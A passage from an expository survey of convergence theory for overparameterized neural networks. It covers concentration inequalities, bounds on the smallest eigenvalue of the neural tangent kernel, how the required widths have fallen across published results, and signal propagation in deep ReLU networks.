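Apart from the squared initial outputs, every random term so far was bounded because the output weights were fixed signs. Du and colleagues also treat the case in which both layers train. The kernel then becomes H(t) + G(t), where G(t) is the second part described earlier, an average of sub-exponential products. Their proof doesn't need to show that G is close to its mean. G is a Gram matrix, so its eigenvalues are nonnegative and adding it to H cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, which lets them drop it. Unbounded terms reappear in the movement of the output weights, because the speed of aᵣ is proportional to σ(wᵣ·xᵢ). A union bound keeps all mn values |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ| below 3√(log(mn/δ)), and this adds a factor of log(m/δ) to the required width.

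In practice, the output weights usually start as Gaussian variables too, and then that workaround no longer applies. Jentzen and Kröger (2026), in *Convergence rates for gradient descent*, analyse this case for activation functions made of finitely many straight pieces, with ReLU as the main example. Their networks have biases (a trainable constant added to each neuron's input) and can have several outputs. The output weights of the hidden neurons are random and stay fixed during training. The biases also weaken the assumption on the data, so that the inputs only have to be distinct. This is enough because a neuron with a bias in effect receives the input (x, 1), and two different vectors of this form are never parallel. The condition cannot be weakened further in general, because no network can fit two identical inputs with different labels.

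For a single output, and up to a common scale, the kernel entry at initialisation is now

(1 + xᵢ·xⱼ) × (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ² 1{neuron r is on for both xᵢ and xⱼ},

where 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each term contains a squared Gaussian, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. Jentzen and Kröger prove that if Z is a standard Gaussian and A an event independent of it, then Z²1{A} is sub-exponential with τ = 2 and b = 4 in Duchi's notation, the same values as for Z² alone. Independence holds here because the on/off pattern depends only on the first-layer weights. With several outputs, there are also products of two independent Gaussians, which are sub-exponential with τ = b = √2.

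Bernstein's inequality then shows that H(0) is close to its mean at a width of order n² log(n/δ)/λ₀², as before, but with a worse constant. For ReLU and unit inputs, their condition is m ≥ 512(n²/λ₀²) log(2n²/δ), while Hoeffding's inequality with output signs ±1 would give 32 in place of 512. The proof must exclude a deviation of order λ₀/n, which is small enough for the Gaussian part of Bernstein's inequality to apply, so the exponential part of the tail never matters.

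Jentzen and Kröger's final width is nevertheless n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) raised to a power slightly above 1, which is close to the width of Du and colleagues. Jentzen and Kröger still use Markov's inequality for the initial error and for the flips, where the sum now contains terms aᵣ²1{neuron r starts within R of its switching point}.

This sum also satisfies an exponential bound, though the ψ₁ norm gives a cruder one than the moments do. If the event has probability p, the ψ₁ norm of such a term is 2/(1 − (p/(1 + p))²). This is 8/3 when p = 1 and approaches 2, not zero, as p goes to zero, so it barely reflects how rare the event is. The moments are proportional to p, and the k-th is at most ½ k! (8p) 2^(k−2), which is the Bernstein condition from Duchi's lectures with σ² = 8p and b = 2. The chance that the average exceeds twice its mean is then at most exp(−mp/20), so controlling the count again takes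 a width of order 1/R. Even the cruder bound from the ψ₁ norm would need only order 1/R², or n²/λ₀² up to logarithms. With either bound, the n⁴/λ₀⁴ width should carry over to Gaussian output weights, up to logarithmic factors.

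## How few neurons suffice: matrix concentration and the smallest eigenvalue

Two of the four factors of n in the width n⁴/λ₀⁴ come from using the Frobenius norm, although training depends only on the operator norm. Song and Yang point out that the two norms are equal only for matrices of rank one. If the errors in a symmetric 10,000 × 10,000 matrix all had size ε and independent random signs, the Frobenius norm would be 10,000ε and the operator norm only about 200ε.

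### One random matrix per neuron

Let X be the n × d table whose rows are the inputs. Neuron r contributes the matrix

Aᵣ = Dᵣ X Xᵀ Dᵣ

to the kernel, where Dᵣ is diagonal, with a 1 for every input that turns the neuron on and a 0 for the others. H(0) is the average of A₁, …, Aₘ. These matrices are independent because the neurons' weights are. None has a negative eigenvalue, and none has an eigenvalue above ‖X‖², the squared operator norm of the data table. For inputs of length 1, ‖X‖² is 1 if they are orthogonal, close to n if they nearly coincide, and of order n/d for n ≥ d random directions.

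The matrix Chernoff inequality covers sums of this kind. In the version given by *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, Y is a sum of independent random n × n matrices whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and B, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean of Y. Then for 0 ≤ t < 1,

P(λ_min(Y) ≤ tμ) ≤ n · exp(−(1 − t)² μ/(2B)).

For the sum of the Aᵣ, μ = mλ₀ and B = ‖X‖². Taking t = 3/4, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least 3λ₀/4 with probability at least 1 − δ once

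m ≥ 32 (‖X‖²/λ₀) log(n/δ).

The entry-by-entry argument needed (8n²/λ₀²) log(2n²/δ) neurons. At n = 100 and λ₀ = δ = 0.1, that is 98 million, whereas the matrix concentration bound needs at most 221,000 because ‖X‖² never exceeds n.

The factor n in front of the exponential is the dimension factor. It arises because the matrix version of Chernoff's method bounds the trace of the exponential of sY, which is a sum of n eigenvalues. It adds only a log n term to the required width, and orthonormal inputs show that no proof can avoid this term in general. For such inputs, H(0) is diagonal, its i-th entry is the fraction of neurons active on xᵢ, and λ₀ = 1/2. With many fewer than log₂ n neurons, some input probably activates none of them, and the smallest eigenvalue is then zero. The inequality requires 64 log(n/δ) neurons here, which is about 880 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, compared with 76 billion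 for the entry-by-entry bound.

Matrix Bernstein inequalities bound deviations in both directions. For independent mean-zero symmetric matrices Zᵣ with operator norm at most B,

P(‖Σᵣ Zᵣ‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n · exp(−(t²/2)/(v + Bt/3)), with v = ‖Σᵣ E Zᵣ²‖.

This is the scalar inequality with a dimension factor and a matrix variance. Song and Yang use a bound of this type to show that H(0) is close to H∞ at a width of order (β/λ₀² + α/λ₀) log(n/δ), where α bounds the operator-norm distance between one neuron's matrix and H∞, and β is the norm of that neuron's variance matrix. When β is as large as n², this width is no better than the one from the entry-by-entry bound. Chernoff's inequality does better because it doesn't need to control upward fluctuations, which don't lower the smallest eigenvalue.

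### Matrices without an upper limit

If the output weights are Gaussian, or if the output layer also trains, the norm of one neuron's matrix is unbounded, so no finite B exists for either inequality. The norm is still sub-exponential, with ψ₁ norm K.

Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2018), in *Uniform Hanson-Wright type concentration inequalities for unbounded entries via the entropy method*, replace B by M, the ψ₁ norm of the largest of the m matrix norms, and the dimension n by the effective rank r, the trace of the variance matrix divided by its operator norm. Their tail bound is, up to constants, r · exp(−c min(u²/v, u/M)) for deviations u above a multiple of M and √v. M can exceed K by a factor of log m, because the largest of m sub-exponential variables typically grows like log m, and in general K cannot replace M in the bound.

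Kroshnin and Suvorikova (2024), in *Bernstein-type and Bennett-type inequalities for unbounded matrix martingales*, give explicit constants. In the sub-exponential case, the largest eigenvalue of the sum is at most

√(2vx) + 3Kx log(eU/√v)

with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−x), where U² is the sum of the squared ψ₁ norms. For m identically distributed neurons, U² and v both grow in proportion to m, so the logarithm does not depend on the width. It compares the ψ₁ norm of one neuron's matrix with its standard deviation, the same mismatch that makes the scalar ψ₁ bound loose for rare events.

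The smallest eigenvalue is easier to bound if we discard every neuron whose matrix has norm above a multiple of K log(K/λ₀). The neurons' matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so removing some of them can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum, and a lower bound for the remaining neurons also holds for the whole network. Discarding them reduces the mean by only a fraction of λ₀, and Chernoff's inequality then gives a width of order (K/λ₀) log(K/λ₀) log(n/δ). A condition of this form, with K of order n, appears in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) for networks of any depth.

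### The fall in the required width

The networks have to be so wide because of training rather than closeness at initialisation. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, separates the two width requirements. The Chernoff step requires a width proportional to log(n/δ)/λ₀, while keeping the kernel stable during training requires one proportional to 1/λ₀³. Any reduction in the required width therefore has to come mainly from the training step.

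Working with whole matrices also improves that step. Let J be the n × md matrix of the predictions' gradients, so that H = JJᵀ, and let W be the matrix of all first-layer weights. While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least μ, the error ‖y − u‖ falls at a rate ‖Jᵀ(y − u)‖²/‖y − u‖, which is at least √μ times the speed ‖Jᵀ(y − u)‖ at which W moves. Each unit of movement therefore reduces the error by at least √μ, so W moves a total distance of at most ‖y − u(0)‖/√μ.

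For an activation whose second derivative is at most b, moving W by a distance S changes J by at most b‖X‖S/√m in operator norm. The smallest singular value of J starts near √λ₀ and can afford a change of that order. With S of order ‖y − u(0)‖/√λ₀ and an initial squared error of order n, this gives

m ≳ n‖X‖²/λ₀² (smooth activation).

A ReLU's derivative jumps, so J changes through the neurons that switch. The squared change in J is at most ‖X‖² times the largest share of neurons that switch for any one input. In the worst case the neurons nearest their switching points do all the moving, and a total movement S can then switch a share of order (S²/m)^(1/3). Requiring ‖X‖²(S²/m)^(1/3) to stay below a fraction of λ₀ gives

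m ≳ n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴ (ReLU).

Up to constants, these widths match those in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019), which scales the output weights differently and uses the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)² in place of λ₀. In the worst case, ‖X‖² = n, the ReLU width is again n⁴/λ₀⁴, as in Song and Yang's general theorem. The widths are smaller when the inputs spread over many directions. For random inputs on the sphere with d ≤ n ≤ cd², where c is a small constant, ‖X‖² is of order n/d and the smallest eigenvalue is of order one, so the widths become n²/d for smooth activations and n⁴/d³ for ReLU. The error is then multiplied by 1 − c₁d/n at each step, for another constant c₁, so the number of steps needed grows like n/d.

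Song and Yang reach a width of n²/λ₀⁴, up to logarithms, under different assumptions. They require that every |xᵢ·xⱼ| is at most θ/√n and that α and θ stay bounded as n grows. Random inputs satisfy this only when d exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, so a network of quadratic width then has more than n³ weights.

All these theorems assume that only the first layer is trained. If the output layer is trained too, the proof can use the second part of the kernel instead. That part depends on the ReLU outputs, which change continuously even when neurons switch, so the proof doesn't need to count switches. But neuron r contributes only the rank-one matrix σ(Xwᵣ)σ(Xwᵣ)ᵀ, so this part has a zero eigenvalue whenever m < n. A first-layer matrix Aᵣ can have rank d, so the rank condition there is only md ≥ n.

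*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) uses the second part for smooth activations. When both layers are trained from standard Gaussian weights and n is of order dᵗ for some t ≥ 2, a width of n^1.5/d is enough, or about n^1.5 weights in total. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) proves that a width of n^1.25 is enough for ReLU, with random sub-Gaussian inputs on a sphere whose dimension lies between a small power of n and n. The proof tracks the accumulated error with a differential inequality. The result covers stochastic gradient descent with any batch size, but the theorem gives no explicit step size.

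The smallest width so far comes from outside the near-initialisation regime. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove convergence with only 4 log(n/δ) neurons when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Their proof requires each input to have at least one neuron that is on for it and has an output weight of the right sign, and it does not compare any kernel with its mean. A random neuron meets this condition for a given input with probability 1/4. By a union bound, the probability that some input has no such neuron among m is at most n(3/4)ᵐ, which is below δ once m reaches 4 log(n/δ). The rest of the proof shows that at least one such neuron stays on for each input throughout training.

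The result requires nearly orthogonal inputs. Random inputs are close enough to orthogonal when d is at least of order n², so the network still has about n² log n weights. Training must follow gradient flow, the limit of vanishing step size. Every output weight must also start at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector, which almost never happens with PyTorch's default initialisation. Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without this condition on the output weights.

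The table compares these results. Later work has superseded those in the first two rows. The last column uses n = 10,000 and d = 100 and sets λ₀, δ, constants and logarithms to 1.

| Result | What trains | Inputs | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | ReLU, first layer | No two parallel | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang (2019) | ReLU, first layer | λ₀ > 0 | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
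| Song and Yang (2019) | ReLU, first layer | Nearly orthogonal | n²/λ₀⁴ | Needs d > n |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) | ReLU, first layer | Random, d ≤ n ≤ cd² | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) | Smooth, first layer | Random, d ≤ n ≤ cd² | n²/d | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues (2021) | Smooth, both layers | Generic, n of order dᵗ, t ≥ 2 | n^1.5/d | 10⁴ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022) | ReLU, both layers | Random, sub-Gaussian | n^1.25 | 10⁵ |
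| Dana and colleagues (2025) | ReLU, both layers | Nearly orthogonal, d ≥ Cn² | log n | Needs d ≈ 10⁸ |

In practice, networks need far fewer neurons than most of these bounds require. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, with inputs from the sphere and Gaussian noise as labels, gradient descent fitted the labels once the number of weights exceeded n by a constant factor. In the example, that is a few hundred neurons. Work on general architectures can drop the requirement that every layer be wide. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires one block wider than nd, but it proves only that gradient descent ends near a stationary point, which may not have zero error.

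### What a positive λ₀ asks of the data

For ReLU networks without biases, requiring that no two inputs be parallel, as *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) also does, rules out opposite pairs as well as duplicates. One opposite pair alone does not make λ₀ zero, since no neuron is on for both inputs. Three opposite pairs in a plane do, because the functions of the weights for x and −x combine into the constant x, and three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

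*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) states that the training error never decays when λ₀ = 0. This is too strong for most labels, because the error still shrinks along directions with positive eigenvalues, and only the part of the labels along directions with eigenvalue zero stays unfitted. The paper also stresses that λ₀ is random when the inputs are a random sample, so a complete guarantee has two failure probabilities, one over the data and one over the initial weights.

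As the sample grows, λ₀ can only fall or stay the same, because removing a row and the matching column of a symmetric matrix never lowers its smallest eigenvalue. The closest pair of inputs already gives an upper bound. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the 2 × 2 block of H∞ has smallest eigenvalue

1/2 − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) ≈ θ/(2π),

and λ₀ cannot exceed it. Put n inputs in a plane, and some two of them lie within an angle 2π/n, so λ₀ is at most about 1/n. If the inputs are random, the smallest gap is typically about 2π/n², and λ₀ is at most about 1/n². On a sphere in d dimensions, n points always include a pair at an angle of order n^(−1/(d−1)) or less. With ten dimensions and a million points, that power is still about 0.2. Near-duplicates are thus a much bigger problem for low-dimensional data.

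Smooth activations are more sensitive to close pairs of inputs. Their kernel is a smooth function of the angle θ between inputs, so a close pair reduces the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ to order θ² instead of θ. The smaller λ₀ can offset part of the width they save through better powers of n and λ₀.

### Lower bounds for random inputs

An upper bound on λ₀ needs only one bad pair, but a lower bound has to hold in every direction at once. For ReLU there is a short route. With ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ, the entries of H∞ have the expansion

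ρ/4 + (1/2π)(ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …).

Raising every entry of a Gram matrix to the same whole power gives another Gram matrix, so each term has no negative eigenvalues, and dropping terms can only lower λ₀. Keep the fourth power and everything above it. The diagonal entries then sum to 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, and the off-diagonal ones are at most 0.09ρ⁴. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least the smallest gap between a diagonal entry and the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row, which gives

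λ₀ ≥ 0.09 (1 − n · max ρ⁴).

For independent random directions in d dimensions, |ρ| exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/2). By the union bound over all pairs, every ρ² is at most 2 log(n²/δ)/d with probability at least 1 − δ. So λ₀ ≥ 0.045 whenever n ≤ d²/(8 log²(n²/δ)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, d of about 6,500 is enough. Keeping only higher powers of ρ extends the result to n of order d³, or any fixed power of d, up to logarithms, with a smaller constant than 0.045.

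This argument uses only one property of the inputs, that their inner products concentrate. Many proofs therefore assume Lipschitz concentration, meaning that every function of an input that changes no faster than the input is sub-Gaussian around its mean. The inner product with a fixed unit vector is such a function, and the coordinates of the input need not be independent. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar used this assumption in 2021 for deep ReLU networks, where it is useful because each layer's output is also a Lipschitz function of the input.

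The ρ² term allows sharper bounds but needs a more careful concentration argument. The matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)² is the Gram matrix of the vectors that list all d² products of an input's coordinates. Its rank is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is why n ≤ cd² appears in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's results. The inner product of one of these vectors with the entries of a d × d matrix A is the quadratic form xᵀAx. Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly to this form, because products such as x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ share a factor.

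The Hanson–Wright inequality handles this dependence. If x has independent mean-zero coordinates with variance 1 and ψ₂ norm at most K, then

P(|xᵀAx − tr A| > t) ≤ 2exp(−c · min(t²/(K⁴‖A‖²_F), t/(K²‖A‖))),

where tr A is the trace and ‖A‖_F the Frobenius norm. It has the two regimes of Bernstein's inequality, with the Frobenius norm in the Gaussian part and the operator norm in the exponential part. For diagonal A it is Bernstein's inequality for a weighted sum of squares, so the shared factors cost only a constant. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy extend it to the largest value over a whole family of matrices A. The extension has the same weakness as their matrix inequality: the ψ₂ norm of the largest coordinate replaces K, and they construct a counterexample to show that K itself will not do.

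Bounds of this kind do not cover large samples in a fixed dimension. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) note in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* that earlier results needed the dimension to grow without limit as n grows. They prove upper and lower bounds for any inputs on a sphere of any dimension.

### The cost hidden in λ₀

A width of n⁴/λ₀⁴ grows as the fourth power of the sample size n only if λ₀ does not depend on n. Under the same condition, the guaranteed number of steps for a fixed accuracy, which is of order n²/λ₀², grows as n².

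| Inputs | λ₀ | Width n⁴/λ₀⁴ | Steps n²/λ₀² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, n well below d² | Constant | Order n⁴ | Order n² |
| Any n inputs in a plane | At most about 1/n | At least n⁸ | At least n⁴ |
| Random inputs in a plane | Typically at most about 1/n² | At least n¹² | At least n⁶ |

The pattern in the last row is not specific to inputs in the plane. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Convergence and Generalization of Wide Neural Networks with Large Bias* that the known worst-case lower bounds on λ₀ for separated inputs, which keep a minimum distance from each other, fall like 1/n². A theorem that uses such a bound requires a width of order n¹² even if the separation stays fixed as n grows. For a hundred examples that is 10²⁴ neurons, the same as the n⁶ theorem requires for ten thousand examples with λ₀ set to 1.

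Newer bounds can make the required width even harder to see. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives the width condition as λ_min⁻², with no n. In the smooth case above, the factor in front of 1/λ₀² was n‖X‖², which can be as large as n². Song and colleagues likewise derive their n^1.5/d from a condition that divides by the cube of a smallest singular value of the data, which they treat as constant.

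The guarantees use λ₀ because it covers every possible set of labels. For particular labels it can be far too pessimistic. Song and Yang show that after k steps of size η the training error is close to

(Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)²)^(1/2),

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞. Directions with tiny eigenvalues matter only to the extent that the labels point along them. Labels from a simple function of the input mostly do not, and random labels do. Su and Yang (2019), as Song and colleagues describe their result, prove that gradient descent brings the error close to zero when the function behind the labels has a low-rank approximation, though the width they need presupposes full knowledge of that function.

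## Deep ReLU networks: keeping the signal's length, and losing it with depth

The widths so far are for networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons receive the input itself. In a deeper network, each layer after the first receives the output of the layer below, which is random at initialisation, and an error in one layer carries over into all later ones. If every layer lengthened a signal by 10 per cent, fifty layers would make it 117 times longer, and if every layer shortened it by 10 per cent, about half a per cent would remain. A proof about a deep network therefore has to control a product of L random factors, rather than only averages over a single layer.

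### The length of one signal

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, worked this out for fully connected ReLU networks. The signal starts as h₀ = x, an input of length 1, and passes through the layers by

hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, L,

where σ applies the ReLU to each entry and every entry of Wₖ is an independent Gaussian with variance 2/m. The output is a random linear function of the last signal. Their forward-propagation lemma covers all n training inputs and all layers at once. For any ε up to 1, every length ‖hₖ‖ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, except with probability of order

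nL · exp(−cmε²/L),

where c is a constant.

The proof holds the layers below k fixed and looks only at the randomness in Wₖ. The entries of Wₖhₖ₋₁ are then m independent Gaussians with variance 2‖hₖ₋₁‖²/m. Dividing the new squared length by the old one gives

Qₖ = ‖hₖ‖²/‖hₖ₋₁‖² = (2/m) Σᵣ Zᵣ² 1{Zᵣ > 0},

with independent standard Gaussians Z₁, …, Zₘ. If ω neurons are on, the sum consists of ω squared Gaussians, and its distribution is chi-square with ω degrees of freedom. On average half the neurons are on, and the 2 in the weight variance makes up for the other half, so Qₖ has mean 1. A single term Zᵣ²1{Zᵣ > 0} has mean 1/2 and variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, which gives Qₖ a variance of 5/m.

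The squared length after L layers is the product of the L factors Qₖ, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Allen-Zhu and colleagues treat this sum, after subtracting the mean of each term, as a martingale, a running total whose next step has mean zero given all earlier steps. For a single input the situation is even simpler. The distribution of Qₖ is the same whatever the lower layers did, so the factors are independent. Each log Qₖ has a mean of about −5/(2m) and a standard deviation of about √(5/m). Over L layers the means add up to −5L/(2m), while the standard deviation grows only to √(5L/m). As long as m is much larger than L, Chernoff's method then gives, to leading order,

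P(|log ‖h_L‖²| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−mε²/(10L)).

A more obvious argument would require every layer to keep the squared length to within a factor of 1 ± ε/L. Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that one layer fails to do so by about exp(−cmε²/L²), and a union bound finishes the proof. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this version trivial. It needs a width of order L² instead of L because it allows for the case where all L errors have the same sign, but the errors are as often positive as negative and largely cancel. Suppose there are n = 1,000 inputs and L = 20 layers, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 on the logarithm of the squared length and a failure probability of 0.01. If the constant is 1/10 in both exponents, bounding the sum of logarithms requires a width of about 300,000, and the layer-by-layer argument requires about 6 million.

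Each Qₖ is an average of sub-exponential terms, so its upper tail is Gaussian for deviations up to order one and exponential beyond. Only the Gaussian part matters for the lemma, because a total error of at most 1 spread over many layers leaves a small error in each. To make this rigorous, the proof replaces Qₖ with 1 whenever |log Qₖ| exceeds 1/4, which happens in each layer with probability exp(−cm), far below the failure probability the lemma already allows. Without the replacement, the sum of the logarithms would not have a finite mean, because with probability 2⁻ᵐ all neurons of a layer are off, the signal is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. After the replacement, log Qₖ is sub-Gaussian with a scale of order 1/√m.

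### From the signal's length to zero training error

Gradients travel back through the same matrices, so the proof must also bound how much a product of factors DₖWₖ can stretch a vector. Here Dₖ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on for the input x and a 0 for each neuron that is off. A single factor can more than double the length of some vectors, so multiplying the operator norms of L factors gives a bound exponential in L.

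The result is much better for a vector z chosen in advance. Although the on/off pattern comes from x, the squared length of z is multiplied by the same chi-square factors as before. This is because a Gaussian row g is as likely as −g, exactly one of the two is on for x, and |g·z| is the same for both. The squared length therefore stays within a third of its starting value except with probability exp(−cm/L). That probability is small enough for a union bound over a net of all vectors whose non-zero entries lie in a given set of about c′m/L positions, for a small constant c′. Any vector splits into order L such pieces, and adding up their lengths shows that the whole product has an operator norm at most of order √L.

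Training also requires different inputs to stay distinguishable. Suppose any two inputs are at least Δ apart. One ReLU layer shrinks the distance between two signals by a factor of about 1 − CΔ at worst, so this bound keeps the distance of order Δ after L layers only if Δ is below about 1/L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues can assume this without loss of generality, because any smaller Δ is also a valid lower bound. Their proof then needs all lengths to be accurate to order Δ³, and the forward lemma with ε of that size requires a width of order L log(nL)/Δ⁶. Since Δ is at most about 1/L, this width is at least of order L⁷ log(nL). Preserving one signal's length requires only one factor of L, and most of the remaining powers come from keeping two signals distinguishable.

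As in the two-layer case, the last step bounds the number of neurons that can switch for any set of weights near the initial one. If no weight matrix moves by more than τ in operator norm, at most order mLτ^(2/3) neurons switch in each layer. This bound has the same power of τ as the worst-case count for a two-layer ReLU network, with an extra factor of L.

The resulting theorem says that a width polynomial in n, L and 1/Δ is enough. Gradient descent on the hidden layers then brings the squared error below any target ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−c log² m), in a number of steps of order

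(poly(n, L)/Δ²) · log(1/ε).

The labels can be arbitrary, and the width does not depend on the target error. Similar theorems hold for stochastic gradient descent, convolutional networks, and residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to keep the polynomials small.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved a competing theorem at about the same time in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. They train every layer and use smooth activation functions, such as log(1 + exp(z)). Their theorem assumes a width of order n⁴ · 2^(O(L)) for fully connected networks and n⁴L² for residual networks. They concluded that the residual architecture improves the dependence on depth exponentially.

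The two bounds differ because of the scaling in their residual network. Each layer adds an update multiplied by 1/L, so it stretches a signal by at most 1 + c/L, and L layers together stretch it by at most a constant, eᶜ. In a fully connected network, multiplying the worst-case stretches gives a constant to the power L. The chi-square argument avoids this multiplication. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion for ReLU networks, where a width polynomial in L is enough for both architectures. Their objection seems right, because the exponential gap comes from the method of proof, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the width that fully connected networks need. They also object that the bound divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a recursively defined kernel matrix, which depends on n and L.

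Du, Lee and colleagues reply that the ReLU theorem also requires a large width, which they put at n³⁰L³⁰ with an additional factor log²(1/ε) that Allen-Zhu and colleagues have since removed. For a million examples and 16 layers, with constants set to 1, n³⁰L³⁰ is about 10²¹⁶ neurons, whereas n⁴ · 2ᴸ is about 7 × 10²⁸. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the exponential bound would be smaller up to a depth of about 800.

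### When depth is comparable to width

All these theorems make the network far wider than it is deep. The ratios Qₖ show what happens otherwise. The mean of ‖h_L‖² is 1 at every depth, but its second moment is

E‖h_L‖⁴ = (1 + 5/m)ᴸ ≈ exp(5L/m).

If L and m grow in proportion, the variance of the squared length does not tend to zero. Bernstein's inequality still holds within each layer, but the L layers contribute logarithms with variance 5/m each, so their sum has variance 5L/m, which does not shrink.

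Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel behaves in the same way. Let K(x, x) be the squared length of the network's gradient at the input x, a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix. At initialisation, for layers of equal width m,

E[K(x, x)²] / (E K(x, x))² ≃ exp(5L/m),

where ≃ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that do not depend on L or m. The initial weights need not be Gaussian. A symmetric distribution with a density and a finite fourth moment is enough. For layers of different widths mₖ, the sum Σ 1/mₖ takes the place of L/m, so the narrowest layers count most. One layer of 10 neurons adds as much randomness as 100 layers of 1,000.

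Unspecified constants make the theorem hard to use for a particular network. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact limit as depth and width grow with a fixed ratio β = L/m. For the same initial weights, and an input dimension much smaller than the width, the ratio tends to

exp(5β)/(2β) − (exp(5β) − exp(β))/(8β²).

Their formulas closely matched simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initialisations for each network. The table gives the formula's results for a network of width 1,000. The typical squared length is the median, about exp(−5β/2), and both standard deviations are relative to the mean.

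| Depth | L/m | Typical squared length | Standard deviation of squared length | Standard deviation of K(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 12 | 7.4 |

At depth 1,000 a typical network shrinks the squared length to 8 per cent of its starting value, while a few networks with very large signals keep the mean at 1. The kernel fluctuates a little less than the signal because it sums contributions from all layers. Hanin and Nica write that the standard deviation of K(x, x) is at least as large as its mean whenever L/m stays away from zero, but by the exact formula this holds only when L/m is at least about 0.19. Even at a ratio of 0.01, the kernel of a random network is typically off by a fifth, so a proof that replaces it with its infinite-width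 limit needs a much smaller ratio.

Training also changes such a kernel. Hanin and Nica computed the expected change in K(x, x) after the first step of stochastic gradient descent on a single example x. For the squared loss and inputs of fixed length in d dimensions, this change, relative to the mean of K(x, x), is the step size times a quantity of order (L²/(md)) · exp(5L/m). If depth, width and input dimension grow in proportion, one step of fixed size changes the kernel by an amount comparable to the kernel itself, so the near-initialisation argument fails along with the concentration argument. Assuming a fixed step size overstates the effect somewhat, because K(x, x) grows like L and the largest stable step therefore shrinks like 1/L. Hanin and Nica suggest that networks with a small but non-zero ratio L/m may be stable enough to train and still adapt their kernel to the data.

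Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that with smaller initial weights, of variance s/m with s below 2, the second-moment ratio tends to 1 even when depth and width grow together, so K(x, x) becomes deterministic again. But each layer multiplies the expected squared length of the signal by s/2, so with s = 1.8 only 0.003 per cent of it remains after a hundred layers. Their formula for the mean shows that the kernel then comes almost entirely from the biases of the last few layers, and the weights and the length of the input hardly contribute. For s above 2 the signal explodes, and the kernel fluctuates even more than at s = 2.

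### Heavier tails in deeper layers

Depth also changes the tails of single neurons. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, studied networks with Gaussian weights, which a Bayesian statistician would read as a prior distribution over networks. A network with one neuron per layer shows the effect. Apart from the on/off switches, its k-th unit is a product of k independent Gaussians. The p-th moment of a product of independent factors is the product of their moments, so

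(E|U|ᵖ)^(1/p) grows like (√p)ᵏ = p^(k/2).

By the theorem, units in layer k have moments of exactly this order at every finite width, for ReLU and for other activations that grow linearly in at least one direction. They are sub-Weibull with θ = k/2, the smallest θ for which this holds. Units in the first layer are sub-Gaussian, units in the second are sub-exponential, and units from the third layer on have tails heavier than exponential. The tails do not get heavier with depth in networks with bounded activations such as tanh, because a bounded variable is always sub-Gaussian.

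The problem is even worse for Bernstein's inequality, because the terms in a squared length, or in the kernel, are products of two units. At layer k these products have θ = k, so only the first layer's terms are sub-exponential. Averaging over many neurons does not help in the usual way either, because neurons in the same layer receive the same signal from the layer below and so are not independent. Vladimirova and colleagues prove that all powers of two such units have non-negative covariance, so the units tend to be large together.

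None of this contradicts the forward-propagation lemma. With weight variance 2/m, a unit in layer k, before the ReLU, equals

√(2/m) · ‖hₖ₋₁‖ · Z,

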